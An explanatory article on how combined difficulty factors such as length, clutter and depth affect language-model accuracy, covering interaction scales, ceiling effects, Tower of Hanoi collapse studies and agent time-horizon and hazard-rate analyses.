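# Predicting where AI reasoning fails when several difficulty factors combine

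## What it means for difficulty factors to compound

How often large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, succeed at a task depends on properties such as its length, the number of inferences it takes, and the amount of irrelevant text around the facts that matter. Evaluators often increase one of these properties at a time and measure how accuracy changes, but real tasks usually combine several. A long contract, for example, usually contains many clauses irrelevant to the question, and answering it may also take several inferences. Research on combined difficulty examines what happens when these properties increase together, and whether researchers can predict which combinations will make a given model fail.

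*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) generates puzzles about people whose clothes and habits keep changing. For example, Brent starts in green socks and purple gloves and last listened to classical music. The model then gets a list of updates to apply strictly in order. First, everyone in green socks listens to electronic music. Next, everyone who last listened to classical music and wears purple gloves puts on yellow gloves. The second update doesn't apply to Brent, because the first changed what he last listened to. At the end, the model has to give the colour of Brent's socks. The puzzle becomes longer if there are more updates, deeper if there are more people, more attributes and more conditions per update, and more cluttered if most of the updates concern somebody other than Brent.

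Suppose a model solves nearly all the short cluttered puzzles and nearly all the long clean ones. Can an evaluator predict how it will do on the long cluttered ones without running them? The question matters little for generated puzzles, which can be easily run, but it matters for legal or medical work, where people have to write and mark the test questions. Five properties with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, and testing each with a hundred questions would take more than 100,000 questions. Lists of known weaknesses help only partly. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts failures by the type of reasoning and the type of failure. A user can learn from the survey that irrelevant text derails models, but this doesn't tell them how much irrelevant text it takes in a task of a given length.

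A *difficulty factor* is a property of a task that someone can raise or lower and that affects how often a model succeeds. A *cell* is one combination of factor settings in an experiment, for example puzzles with 100 updates, three people and half the updates irrelevant. A model's *failure region* is the set of combinations in which its success rate falls below a stated level, such as 50%. The *main effect* of a factor is the change in performance it causes, averaged over the settings of the other factors. An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, warn against reading this as two causes working on each other, because statistically it means only that the separate effects do not add up. Whether they add up depends on the scale used to measure performance.

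### Four cells and several predictions

A hypothetical test varies two factors, length and clutter, with two settings each. A model gets 95% of the short, clean puzzles right. Length alone lowers this to 85%, and so does clutter alone. What accuracy should one expect on puzzles that are both long and cluttered?

The obvious answer is 75%. Each factor costs 10 percentage points, so the two together cost 20.

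But the effects can also be calculated as proportions. Length leaves the model with 85/95, or about 89%, of its earlier successes. If clutter reduces the remaining successes by the same proportion, the predicted accuracy is 0.95 × 0.895 × 0.895, or about 76%. This calculation is natural if each factor adds a separate chance of failure, independent of the other.

A third calculation uses the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. The logit is 2.94 at a success rate of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) and 1.73 at 85% (about 5.7 to 1), so each factor lowers it by 1.21. Subtracting 1.21 twice gives a logit of 0.52, or odds of about 1.7 to 1 and a success rate of 63%.

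Now suppose the evaluator runs the long cluttered puzzles and the model does get 63%.

| What combines | Predicted accuracy | An observed 63% is then |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points add | 75% | worse than predicted |
| Success ratios multiply | 76% | worse than predicted |
| Logits add | 63% | as predicted |
| Failure ratios multiply | 55% | better than predicted |

The last row uses failure rates instead of success rates. Each factor alone triples the failure rate, from 5% to 15%, so tripling it twice predicts 45%, which is higher than the model's actual rate of 37%.

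A combined effect is *super-additive* when it does more harm than the sum of the separate effects on a stated scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) applies this definition to the probability of a bad outcome. Take the risk with both factors, subtract the risk with each one alone, and add back the risk with neither. The effect is super-additive if the result is above zero. Here the result is 37 − 15 − 15 + 5 = 12 percentage points. For comparison, the main effect of length is a loss of 16 points, the average of 10 on clean puzzles and 22 on cluttered ones. The drop to 63% success with both factors is therefore super-additive in percentage points. It is also super-additive on the log scale, where adding effects means multiplying success ratios. On the logit scale, the same behaviour shows no interaction.

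The same pattern appears in real data. VanderWeele and Knol give the risk of lung cancer as 0.11% for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the separate increases would give about 1.5%, and multiplying the risk ratios would give about 5.8%, so the combined effect is far more than additive but less than multiplicative. They also point out that if both factors have any effect, there must be an interaction on some scale. A reader who is told that two factors "interact", but not on which scale, therefore learns little more than that both matter.

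### Why a steep fall proves little

The logit prediction is so much lower than 75% because the curve that converts logits back into accuracy is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. Its slope at accuracy *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.0475 at 95%. The same small drop in logits therefore lowers accuracy by about five times as many percentage points at 50% as at 95%. Anything that moves a model from the flat part of the curve near 100% to the steep part will make the other factors look more harmful, even if their effects in logits haven't changed.

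This means that accuracy can fall slowly on easy tasks and then sharply under combined load even if the factors don't interact on the logit scale. The word "compound" doesn't distinguish between difficulties that add up and difficulties that make each other worse. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 6,550 questions about long documents, measuring how much of the document the necessary evidence takes up, how widely it is scattered and how many dependent steps lead to the answer. The paper reports that difficulty "compounds" because questions with moderately high values on all three measures are harder than questions with an extreme value on just one. It also reports that this pattern broadly fits an additive combination of the three. Both statements can be true, and the combined load is a problem for users either way. But the finding, which is exploratory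 and was not formally tested, is evidence that the difficulties add up and should not be cited as evidence that they make each other worse.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) described a hypothetical experiment in which people in two conditions try to recall something after 5 seconds and after 20 seconds. The proportion of correct answers falls further in one condition than in the other. Loftus argued that this doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition, because forgetting is a loss of information in memory and the experiment measures correct answers. If the proportion of correct answers rises in a straight line with the information in memory, the conclusion holds. If it rises along a curve that flattens out as memory improves, people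 may forget faster in that condition, equally fast in both, or faster in the other, depending on the exact curve. Researchers can't tell from the data which curve is right.

An interaction is *removable* if some transformation of the scale makes the effects additive while keeping all the scores in the same order. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate this with driving speeds in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 km/h are the same change in speed, but on a 100 km trip the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. The benefit of an extra 10 km/h therefore depends on the starting speed if it is measured in minutes, but not if it is measured in km/h.

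The puzzle example shows the pattern that worried Loftus. Accuracy on clean and cluttered puzzles differs by 10 points when the puzzles are short and 22 points when they are long, so the two lines on a graph converge towards the top. If accuracy flattens out as some underlying capacity improves, this is the one pattern from which we can conclude nothing about that capacity. But it is also the pattern we would expect if long, cluttered tasks really did overload a model in some special way.

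Crossover interactions, in which a factor's effect reverses direction, remain under any rescaling that preserves order. Suppose clutter lowered accuracy on short puzzles from 95% to 85% but raised it on long ones from 60% to 70%. Such a rescaling cannot turn a gain into a loss, so clutter would still have opposite effects on short and long puzzles. Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example in which one type of hormone therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (a relative risk of 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67).

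With only two settings per factor, an interaction has to cross over, or at least touch, to survive every change of scale. Larger experiments can do better. Loftus describes a further test for designs with at least three settings of each factor, and it applies directly to a grid of puzzle lengths and depths. The accuracies below are Loftus's hypothetical numbers with new labels:

| | Long | Medium length | Short |
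|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Medium depth | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Deep | 10% | 35% | 55% |

No lines cross here, since shorter puzzles always score higher and so do shallower ones. Yet no scale makes the effects of depth and length additive. On such a scale, each cell would be the sum of a contribution from its depth and a contribution from its length. Shallow puzzles of medium length (70%) beat short puzzles of medium depth (65%), and long puzzles of medium depth (45%) beat deep puzzles of medium length (35%). If the effects were additive, adding these two inequalities and canceling the shared terms would show that long shallow puzzles beat short deep ones. But long shallow puzzles score 50% and short deep ones score 55%. Measurement theorists call this a failure of double cancellation. In a real experiment, the margins would have to be larger than sampling error, which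 is difficult when some are only 5 points.

Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions in two-by-two designs in the 2008 volume of a journal on ageing, and only four clearly crossed over. In genetics, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 significant interactions between sex and genetic scores for various traits. Taking logarithms of the trait made 23% of them lose significance, and 46% did so under some power transformation. An apparently overwhelming interaction for height disappeared on the log scale, while those for testosterone largely persisted. These percentages come from other fields with other measurements, so they don't carry over to language models, but they do suggest that scale should be among the first things to check when someone reports an interaction.

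### Ceilings and floors

A *ceiling effect* is a loss of information that occurs when scores are too close to 100% to show real differences. A *floor effect* is the same loss at the bottom of the scale. Both make the problem with scales worse, because transforming the scores cannot recover a difference that the test did not record.

Evaluators probably worry most about factors that look harmless alone but cause many failures together. For example, a model might get 99% with length alone, 99% with clutter alone and about 50% with both. Whether this is an interaction on the logit scale depends on the model's accuracy on short, clean puzzles. If that baseline is 99.5%, adding the two effects on the logit scale predicts 98% for the combination, so a result of 50% is a huge interaction. If the baseline is 99.99%, the odds of success start at 9,999 to 1 and each factor alone cuts them to 99 to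 1, so the additive prediction is 49.5% and there is no logit interaction to explain. A test of 100 short, clean puzzles is too small to distinguish these baselines, since a model with 99.5% accuracy has a 61% chance of a perfect score. With 1,000 puzzles, one would expect about five errors at the lower baseline and probably none at the higher one.

Wagenmakers and colleagues classify an interaction as borderline when one factor seems to have no effect at one setting of the other. Strictly speaking, no change of scale removes such an interaction. But the classification depends on the effect being exactly zero, and small effects are hardest to detect when performance is at ceiling or at chance. They advise against basing a claim of zero effect on a condition that was too easy or too hard.

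Easy cells are a growing problem for AI evaluation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 text benchmarks, found widespread saturation, with the best models' scores bunched together. Scores were less bunched on benchmarks with more test items, which fits the arithmetic above.

Near the bottom of the accuracy range, the distortion runs in the opposite direction. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions still scores about 25%. If length alone has already lowered accuracy to that level, adding clutter can't lower it further, and the factors will seem to weaken each other's effects. The ordinary logit scale does not correct this, because it treats 0% rather than 25% as the lowest possible score.

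### Choosing a scale for a purpose

One response is to accept only crossover interactions as genuine. Berrington de González and Cox think that goes too far, because it would overlook important removable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept interactions in the observed scores as long as no one treats them as facts about the underlying process. Most of this disagreement disappears once we specify what the number will be used for.

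Accuracy is the right scale for measuring a user's risk. Someone who gives the model 1,000 long tasks that contain irrelevant text will get about 370 wrong answers, even though the effects of length and irrelevant text add up in logits. Differences in percentage points also show where help is worth most. Removing the irrelevant text from 100 long puzzles would correct 22 answers, compared with 10 for 100 short puzzles. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about a scarce drug. They argue that the doses should go to the group in which they cure the most people, and that comparing ratios can lead to the wrong choice of group.

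Percentage points are a poor scale for predicting untested combinations. Suppose depth is a third factor that also lowers accuracy from 95% to 85% on its own, and that every pair of factors gives 63%. A model that adds logits predicts 34% for a puzzle that is long, deep and cluttered. A model in percentage points can match the seven tested cells just as well if it includes an extra 12-point drop for each pair, and it predicts 29%. These predictions are close, but with a fourth factor of the same kind, the logit model predicts 13% and the percentage-point model predicts an impossible minus 17%.

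This is a good reason to extrapolate on a scale that stays between 0% and 100%, as most statistical work on model failures does, but it doesn't show that the logit is the true scale. Item response theory, a family of models that relate each right or wrong answer to the test taker's ability and the question's properties, also commonly uses the logit. The probit, a close relative based on the bell curve, stays within the same range but gives 67% in the two-factor example, where the logit gives 63%. These two reasonable choices already differ by 4 points one step beyond the data, and the difference should matter more further out.

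For factors that vary continuously, such as length, Berrington de González and Cox suggest that it may sometimes be best to drop the language of main effects and interactions and estimate the expected result as a function of all the factors. A failure region is then the set of factor combinations where the expected result falls below the chosen level. The test of the estimate is whether it correctly predicts results for combinations that nobody has tried.

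Two questions therefore need separate evidence: whether the factors interact on a stated scale, and whether a map fitted on some combinations predicts the results on untested ones. A map with no interaction terms can predict well if its scale suits the task, and a well-established interaction may still be useless for prediction outside the range of settings where it was measured.

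## Models and experiments that vary one factor

The simplest account of failure on long tasks treats a task as a chain of steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, errors occur independently, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The model then gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes a ten-step task about 99% of the time and a thousand-step task about 37% of the time.

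The consequences are easy to see in Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that many of these studies use. The player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *N* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|
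| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse between 8 and 12 discs, although the model is equally accurate on each move in every row. The curve has this shape partly because the horizontal axis counts discs, while the risk of failure depends on the number of moves, and partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing. A score that gave credit for each correct move would stay at 99.9% throughout.

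The same model also predicts that length will interact with other factors on the logit scale. Suppose irrelevant text in the prompt triples the error rate per move, from 0.1% to 0.3%. Success then falls from 88% to 68% with 7 discs, and from 36% to 5% with 10. The loss in logits is 1.2 with 7 discs and 2.4 with 10, so the effects of length and irrelevant text are super-additive on that scale, even though the text affects every move equally at every length. The effects add up only after taking logarithms twice. If *S* is the success rate, then ln(−ln *S*) = ln *n* + ln(−ln *p*), with one term for length and one for the reliability of each step. An evaluator who finds a logit interaction between length and another factor should therefore first check whether accumulated errors already account for it.

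### A puzzle study and its critics

The best-known one-factor experiment, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), seems to show something worse than accumulating slips. It tested large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles that were each made harder by raising a single number. In Tower of Hanoi, this is the number of discs. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers have to swap places, which takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves with *N* checkers a side. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near a rival agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model has to rearrange stacked blocks. The team analysed 25 answers per model at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and checked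 every move with a simulator.

Shojaee and colleagues also compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, for example Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 discs in Tower of Hanoi, at four checkers a side (24 moves) in Checker Jumping, and at three pairs (11 moves) in River Crossing. Near the point of collapse, these models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they were mostly well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit in how current models use extra computation.

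*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) says the comment started as a joke but accepts some of its criticisms.

The criticism of River Crossing is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition for a solution: the boat must hold at least four people, or the number of pairs must be at most 2*k* − 1, where *k* is the boat's capacity. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for larger groups, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and the models scored zero on them. The appendix to *The Illusion of Thinking* now restricts the analysis to fewer than six pairs. The impossible puzzles don't explain all the failures, though, since the models already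 failed at three pairs with a two-person boat, which is solvable.

Lawsen's point about output limits is weaker. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before that. Lawsen's revised argument is that models stop early to keep their answers short, and the comment cites outputs that give the reason "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some of the results for very large puzzles. But Shojaee and colleagues found that errors typically began around move 40 of the 255 needed for 8 discs, long before the answer would have become unwieldy. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer hit the limit, and the study concludes that token limits weren't the main constraint.

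Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for a firm estimate. Shojaee and colleagues object that using code sidesteps the ability they wanted to measure, because writing down a well-known recursive procedure is a different task from carrying it out for hundreds of moves without a slip. Their own results fit this distinction, since models given the algorithm in the prompt still collapsed at roughly the same point.

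### Whether a constant error rate explains the collapse

Shojaee and colleagues argue against one version of the *p*ⁿ explanation for the collapse, in which random sampling of each token introduces errors that accumulate. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which always picks the most probable token, and it still collapsed at 8 discs. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% at that size and collapsed at 9. This rules out sampling noise as the main cause, but a model can also make errors of computation at temperature zero. The test is also limited because the start and goal never change, so there is only one Tower of Hanoi puzzle for each number of discs. Repeated runs at temperature zero should give nearly the same answer each time, which makes success at a given size close to all or nothing.

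The positions of the first errors are better evidence. If a model has a constant error rate and typically makes its first mistake around move 40, it should solve the 31-move puzzle with 5 discs only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but fewer than 50 with 12. With a constant error rate, the first mistake would come at about the same place in both. In River Crossing it rarely got past the fourth move. These observations don't fit a single error rate per move for all sizes and puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing is so hard because larger versions are rare on the web and therefore in the training data.

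Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also assume that errors accumulate, but not that they are independent. They studied repetitive tasks with a definite answer, such as arithmetic, list reversal and Tower of Hanoi, and found that *p*ⁿ fits poorly. In their model, small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism (the part of the network that picks out which earlier tokens matter) add up across the text, and the answer goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Because the inaccuracies are correlated, their total typically grows in proportion to length. Accuracy then depends on two fitted numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which errors can push the output. When *q* is 2, accuracy is 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)), where *c* is the length of the task.

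Suppose two models both succeed half the time at 100 steps. If the first has a constant error rate per step, it succeeds 71% of the time at 50 steps and 25% at 200. If the second follows Raju and Netrapalli's formula with *q* = 2, it succeeds 94% of the time at 50 steps and 16% at 200. At 25 steps the second model fails only about once in 65,000 attempts, so no practical test of short tasks would give warning. The formula fitted well across most of eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, though it deviated systematically in some cases and failed outright in one. A gradual process can therefore produce a fairly sharp collapse, but evaluators can't extrapolate from short tasks unless they know which curve applies.

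Newer models have different thresholds but still show the same pattern. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and to newer systems such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, and attributed sharp collapse on Tower of Hanoi to local errors that compound. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on circuits of increasing depth. Both collapsed at large depths when they had to reason unaided, but letting them write and run code greatly reduced the collapse. Because most of the tests were at large depths, the study doesn't establish where the collapse begins. It does show that a threshold depends on both the model and its tools, so one measured without code execution may be a poor guide to performance with it.

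The pattern extends beyond puzzles. Malek and colleagues built tasks that get more tedious without getting harder in principle, such as counting several words in a paragraph. OpenAI's o1 model scored at least 95% on their shorter paragraphs, with five attempts allowed per problem. It scored below 40% when it had to count three or more words in paragraphs with a minimum size of 2,000, compared with 50 and 150 in the main test. They attribute many of the failures to accumulated small errors, but also point out that longer problems usually contain more text to search. Changing a single number in a test can therefore raise more than one kind of difficulty.

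### Nine factors, one at a time

*Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes the one-factor approach further than any other work discussed here. It defines nine dimensions of difficulty for algebra problems, including nesting depth, the length of a chain of dependent steps, the size of the numbers, and the number of parallel branches. A problem with *K* branches is a sum of *K* products of single digits, such as 3×2 + 6×5 for two branches. The problem generator raises one dimension and keeps the other eight at their minimum. The study tested seven models, from Llama 3 8B to Qwen3 235B, at temperature zero, with a reported 50 problems per level.

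Every model scored 100% up to 12 branches, but accuracy collapsed for all of them between 20 and 30. Because models of very different sizes failed at the same point, Patil and colleagues conclude that transformers, the type of neural network behind all these models, have a hard architectural limit on how many intermediate results they can hold.

This claim goes well beyond the evidence. All seven models are instruction-tuned, and the study doesn't compare them with reasoning models or a different architecture. It varies size, so it can suggest that size doesn't help, but it can't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of other things the models and tests share. For example, a shared limit on answer length could also produce a shared threshold. The task also doesn't require a model to hold 30 results at once. The prompt asked for step-by-step solutions, so a model can write down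 each product, add it to a running total, and carry only that total forward.

The reported scores also raise doubts about the sample size. Several models scored 17% or 67% at some levels, which is impossible with 50 problems because every score would be a multiple of 2%. Six problems would give these figures after rounding. The paper says elsewhere that 50 problems per dimension are enough for a complete profile, and 50 problems spread over the eight levels of nesting depth would come to about six per level. If so, the cliffs are much less certain than they look, because a model with a true accuracy of 61% has about a 5% chance of getting all six problems right.

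More fundamentally, the design cannot show how difficulty factors interact, however many questions it uses. Suppose each level of depth lowers a model's performance by *a* logits, each level of branching lowers it by *b* logits, and the two together lower it by a further *c* logits times the product of their levels. If we count levels from the minimum, this last term is zero whenever either factor is at its minimum. A design that raises one factor at a time always keeps at least one of them there, so its results would be the same whatever the value of *c*. The nine dimensions have 89 levels between them, and the full grid would have about 690 million combinations, although some would be impossible to construct. The experiment covers only those in which at most one dimension is above its minimum.

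Patil and colleagues discuss interactions between factors, but their data don't test them. They say that large numbers matter only in multiplication, yet every problem in their test of number size uses multiplication. They call parallel branching and the complexity of each branch independent because Llama 3 8B handles the first normally but fails early on the second. This shows that the model's thresholds for the two factors differ, but not what happens when both are moderately high. Nearly all models scored close to 100% on every operator from negation to powers, and they suggest that hard operators become catastrophic only in combination with other difficulties. A one-factor test would miss such a failure, and only an experiment that crosses the factors could confirm it.

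### Time horizons and half-lives

Agents are language models that carry out a task by using tools over many steps. Because their tasks vary so much, researchers often measure a task's length by how long a skilled human would take. The best-known example is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, which gives agents mostly software tasks and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half of the tasks in the suite that take a skilled human two hours. The agent itself may take more or less time.

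The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

*t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. Each doubling of task length lowers the logit of the success probability by β ln 2. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so the two horizons are closer together when the curve is steeper.

Horizon estimates depend on the choice of curve. In a research note from March 2026, METR shows that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9 if it got perfect scores on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes, even though its results would only have improved. A few failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Several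 of the curves METR tested performed about equally well on task families left out of the fitting. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve based on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given success so far. If the hazard rate is constant for each minute a human would take, success declines exponentially with task length and each agent has a half-life. This is *p*ⁿ again, with minutes as the steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

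The hypothesis predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction given the noise, and found that the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's with one fewer parameter.

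Later analyses used the Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *s* sets the time scale. The hazard falls over time if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* equals 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites fitted *k* values of between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because of these fits. With a 50% horizon of one hour and *k* = 0.7, an agent should succeed on 32% of two-hour tasks and 77% of 15-minute tasks, compared with 25% and 84% under a constant hazard.

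A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same curve as agents getting safer as they proceed would, perhaps by learning about the task or recovering from mistakes. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a constant 10% chance that an agent fails in each hour of work, and the other half are hard, with a constant 50% chance.

| Task length | Success on easy type | Success on hard type | Success overall | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
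|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

The last column compares each overall success rate with the rate for tasks one hour shorter. The figure falls from 30% to 11% because the agent has already failed nearly all of the hard tasks by the later hours, so most of its remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao proves the stronger result that any curve of METR's form with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. It could also come from tasks whose hazards rise. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't distinguish these explanations, since they all predict the same curve.

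### What repeated runs add

Running an agent on the same task more than once can distinguish between these explanations. In the example, the agent succeeds on 53% of two-hour tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard, two runs on the same task would both succeed 28% of the time. With the two types of task, both would succeed 36% of the time, because an agent that succeeds once is probably working on an easy task.

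This 36% is also the success rate for a single run on four-hour tasks, because under a constant hazard, doing a two-hour task twice carries the same risk as doing a four-hour task of the same type once. This holds for any mixture of task types. Zhao uses the relationship to test whether the hazard is constant. The test measures how often two runs both succeed on tasks of a given length, then finds how many times longer a task would have to be for a single run to succeed at that rate. A factor of two indicates a constant hazard. A larger factor means that the hazard falls within tasks, and a smaller one means that it rises.

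In METR's data, tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks also differ in subject and in how messy they are.

When Zhao applied the test to METR's public data, no model showed clear evidence of a hazard that falls within tasks. For the five frontier models in the older data release, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to avoid shared glitches. The evidence from the newer release is less clear. Nine of ten frontier models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that humans had completed under timed conditions.

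The test relies on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify. Separate runs of a task must be independent, and the mixture of easy and hard tasks must not change with length. Interpreting the result as a hazard within a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task. If longer tasks are harder for agents in ways that human time doesn't capture, the test gives the same result as it would for a rising hazard. To settle this, Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. The analysis does establish that the falling curves are not evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

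### Two studies that seem to disagree

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, counted steps directly as nine models did four kinds of artificial task, such as tracking account balances, editing a string, or following a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Mittal compared three shapes of decline in success, and the geometric one (*p*ⁿ) fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in 23,392 attempts, and concluded that success declines faster than geometrically.

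Mittal's count shows only that the geometric curve usually fit better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. On the hidden-chain task, several of the stronger models clearly departed from the geometric curve. Under a geometric law, the success rate at 16 steps should be the square of the rate at 8. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps, which predicts 76% at 16, but its actual rate was only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, below the predicted 45%. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per cell, but chance can't explain a gap as large as Qwen2.5-72B's.

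Mittal also reports that the hazard rises within a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. That fall doesn't show a rising hazard, because the hazard is the chance of failing at the next step given success so far, whereas the average includes steps taken after the agent has already gone wrong. Mittal finds that agents rarely recover from an error. If they never recovered, average accuracy over 15 steps would fall from 86% in the first third to 51% in the last third even with a constant 5% chance of a first error at each step. Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks are harder to defend, because they give 42% success at eight steps from a reliability of 0.61 per step, when 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

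Mittal's study also compared full and shortened records of the agent's earlier turns, holding the number of operations equal. Success fell by 0.69 logits per doubling of steps with the shortened record and by 0.44 with the full one. Mittal concludes that the decline is driven by the number of steps and not the amount of text. The comparison is good evidence against simply cutting the history, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of text length because shortening the record also removed some of the agent's own earlier work.

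Khanal and colleagues grouped tasks by how long they take people: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30, 30 to 120, and 120 or more. To test for geometric decline, they treated tasks in the third range (long) as about four times as long as tasks in the first (short). Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks, so they predicted 0.758⁴, or 33%, for the long ones. It succeeded on 22.2%, which they count as a faster than geometric decline. But a task of at least 30 minutes is at least six times as long as one of at most 5, and a factor of six gives a prediction of 19%, slightly below the model's actual result. Even with the factor of four, eight of the ten models beat the geometric prediction on long tasks. Average success also rose slightly from the third range to the fourth, from 50.5% to 52.1%, which no theory of steadily accumulating errors predicts.

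Most of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as length. Mittal's steps depend on each other, and one mistake usually ruins the result. Khanal and colleagues mixed types of task in which the same amount of human time can mean very different amounts of work for the agent. Some document tasks that take a human 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. On their measure of partial completion, software scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks, but document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. DeepSeek V3, which appears in both studies, succeeded on 80% of Khanal and colleagues' tasks that would take a human two hours or more, but on only 27% of Mittal's 16-link chains. A success curve from either study would therefore predict the other's results badly, even for the same model.

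## Factorial experiments and the CogniLoad study

A factorial experiment varies several factors independently and tests them in combination. Two puzzle lengths and two amounts of irrelevant text, for example, give four combinations, called cells. A *full factorial* design tests all four, including the long puzzles with the larger amount of irrelevant text, which one-factor experiments leave out.

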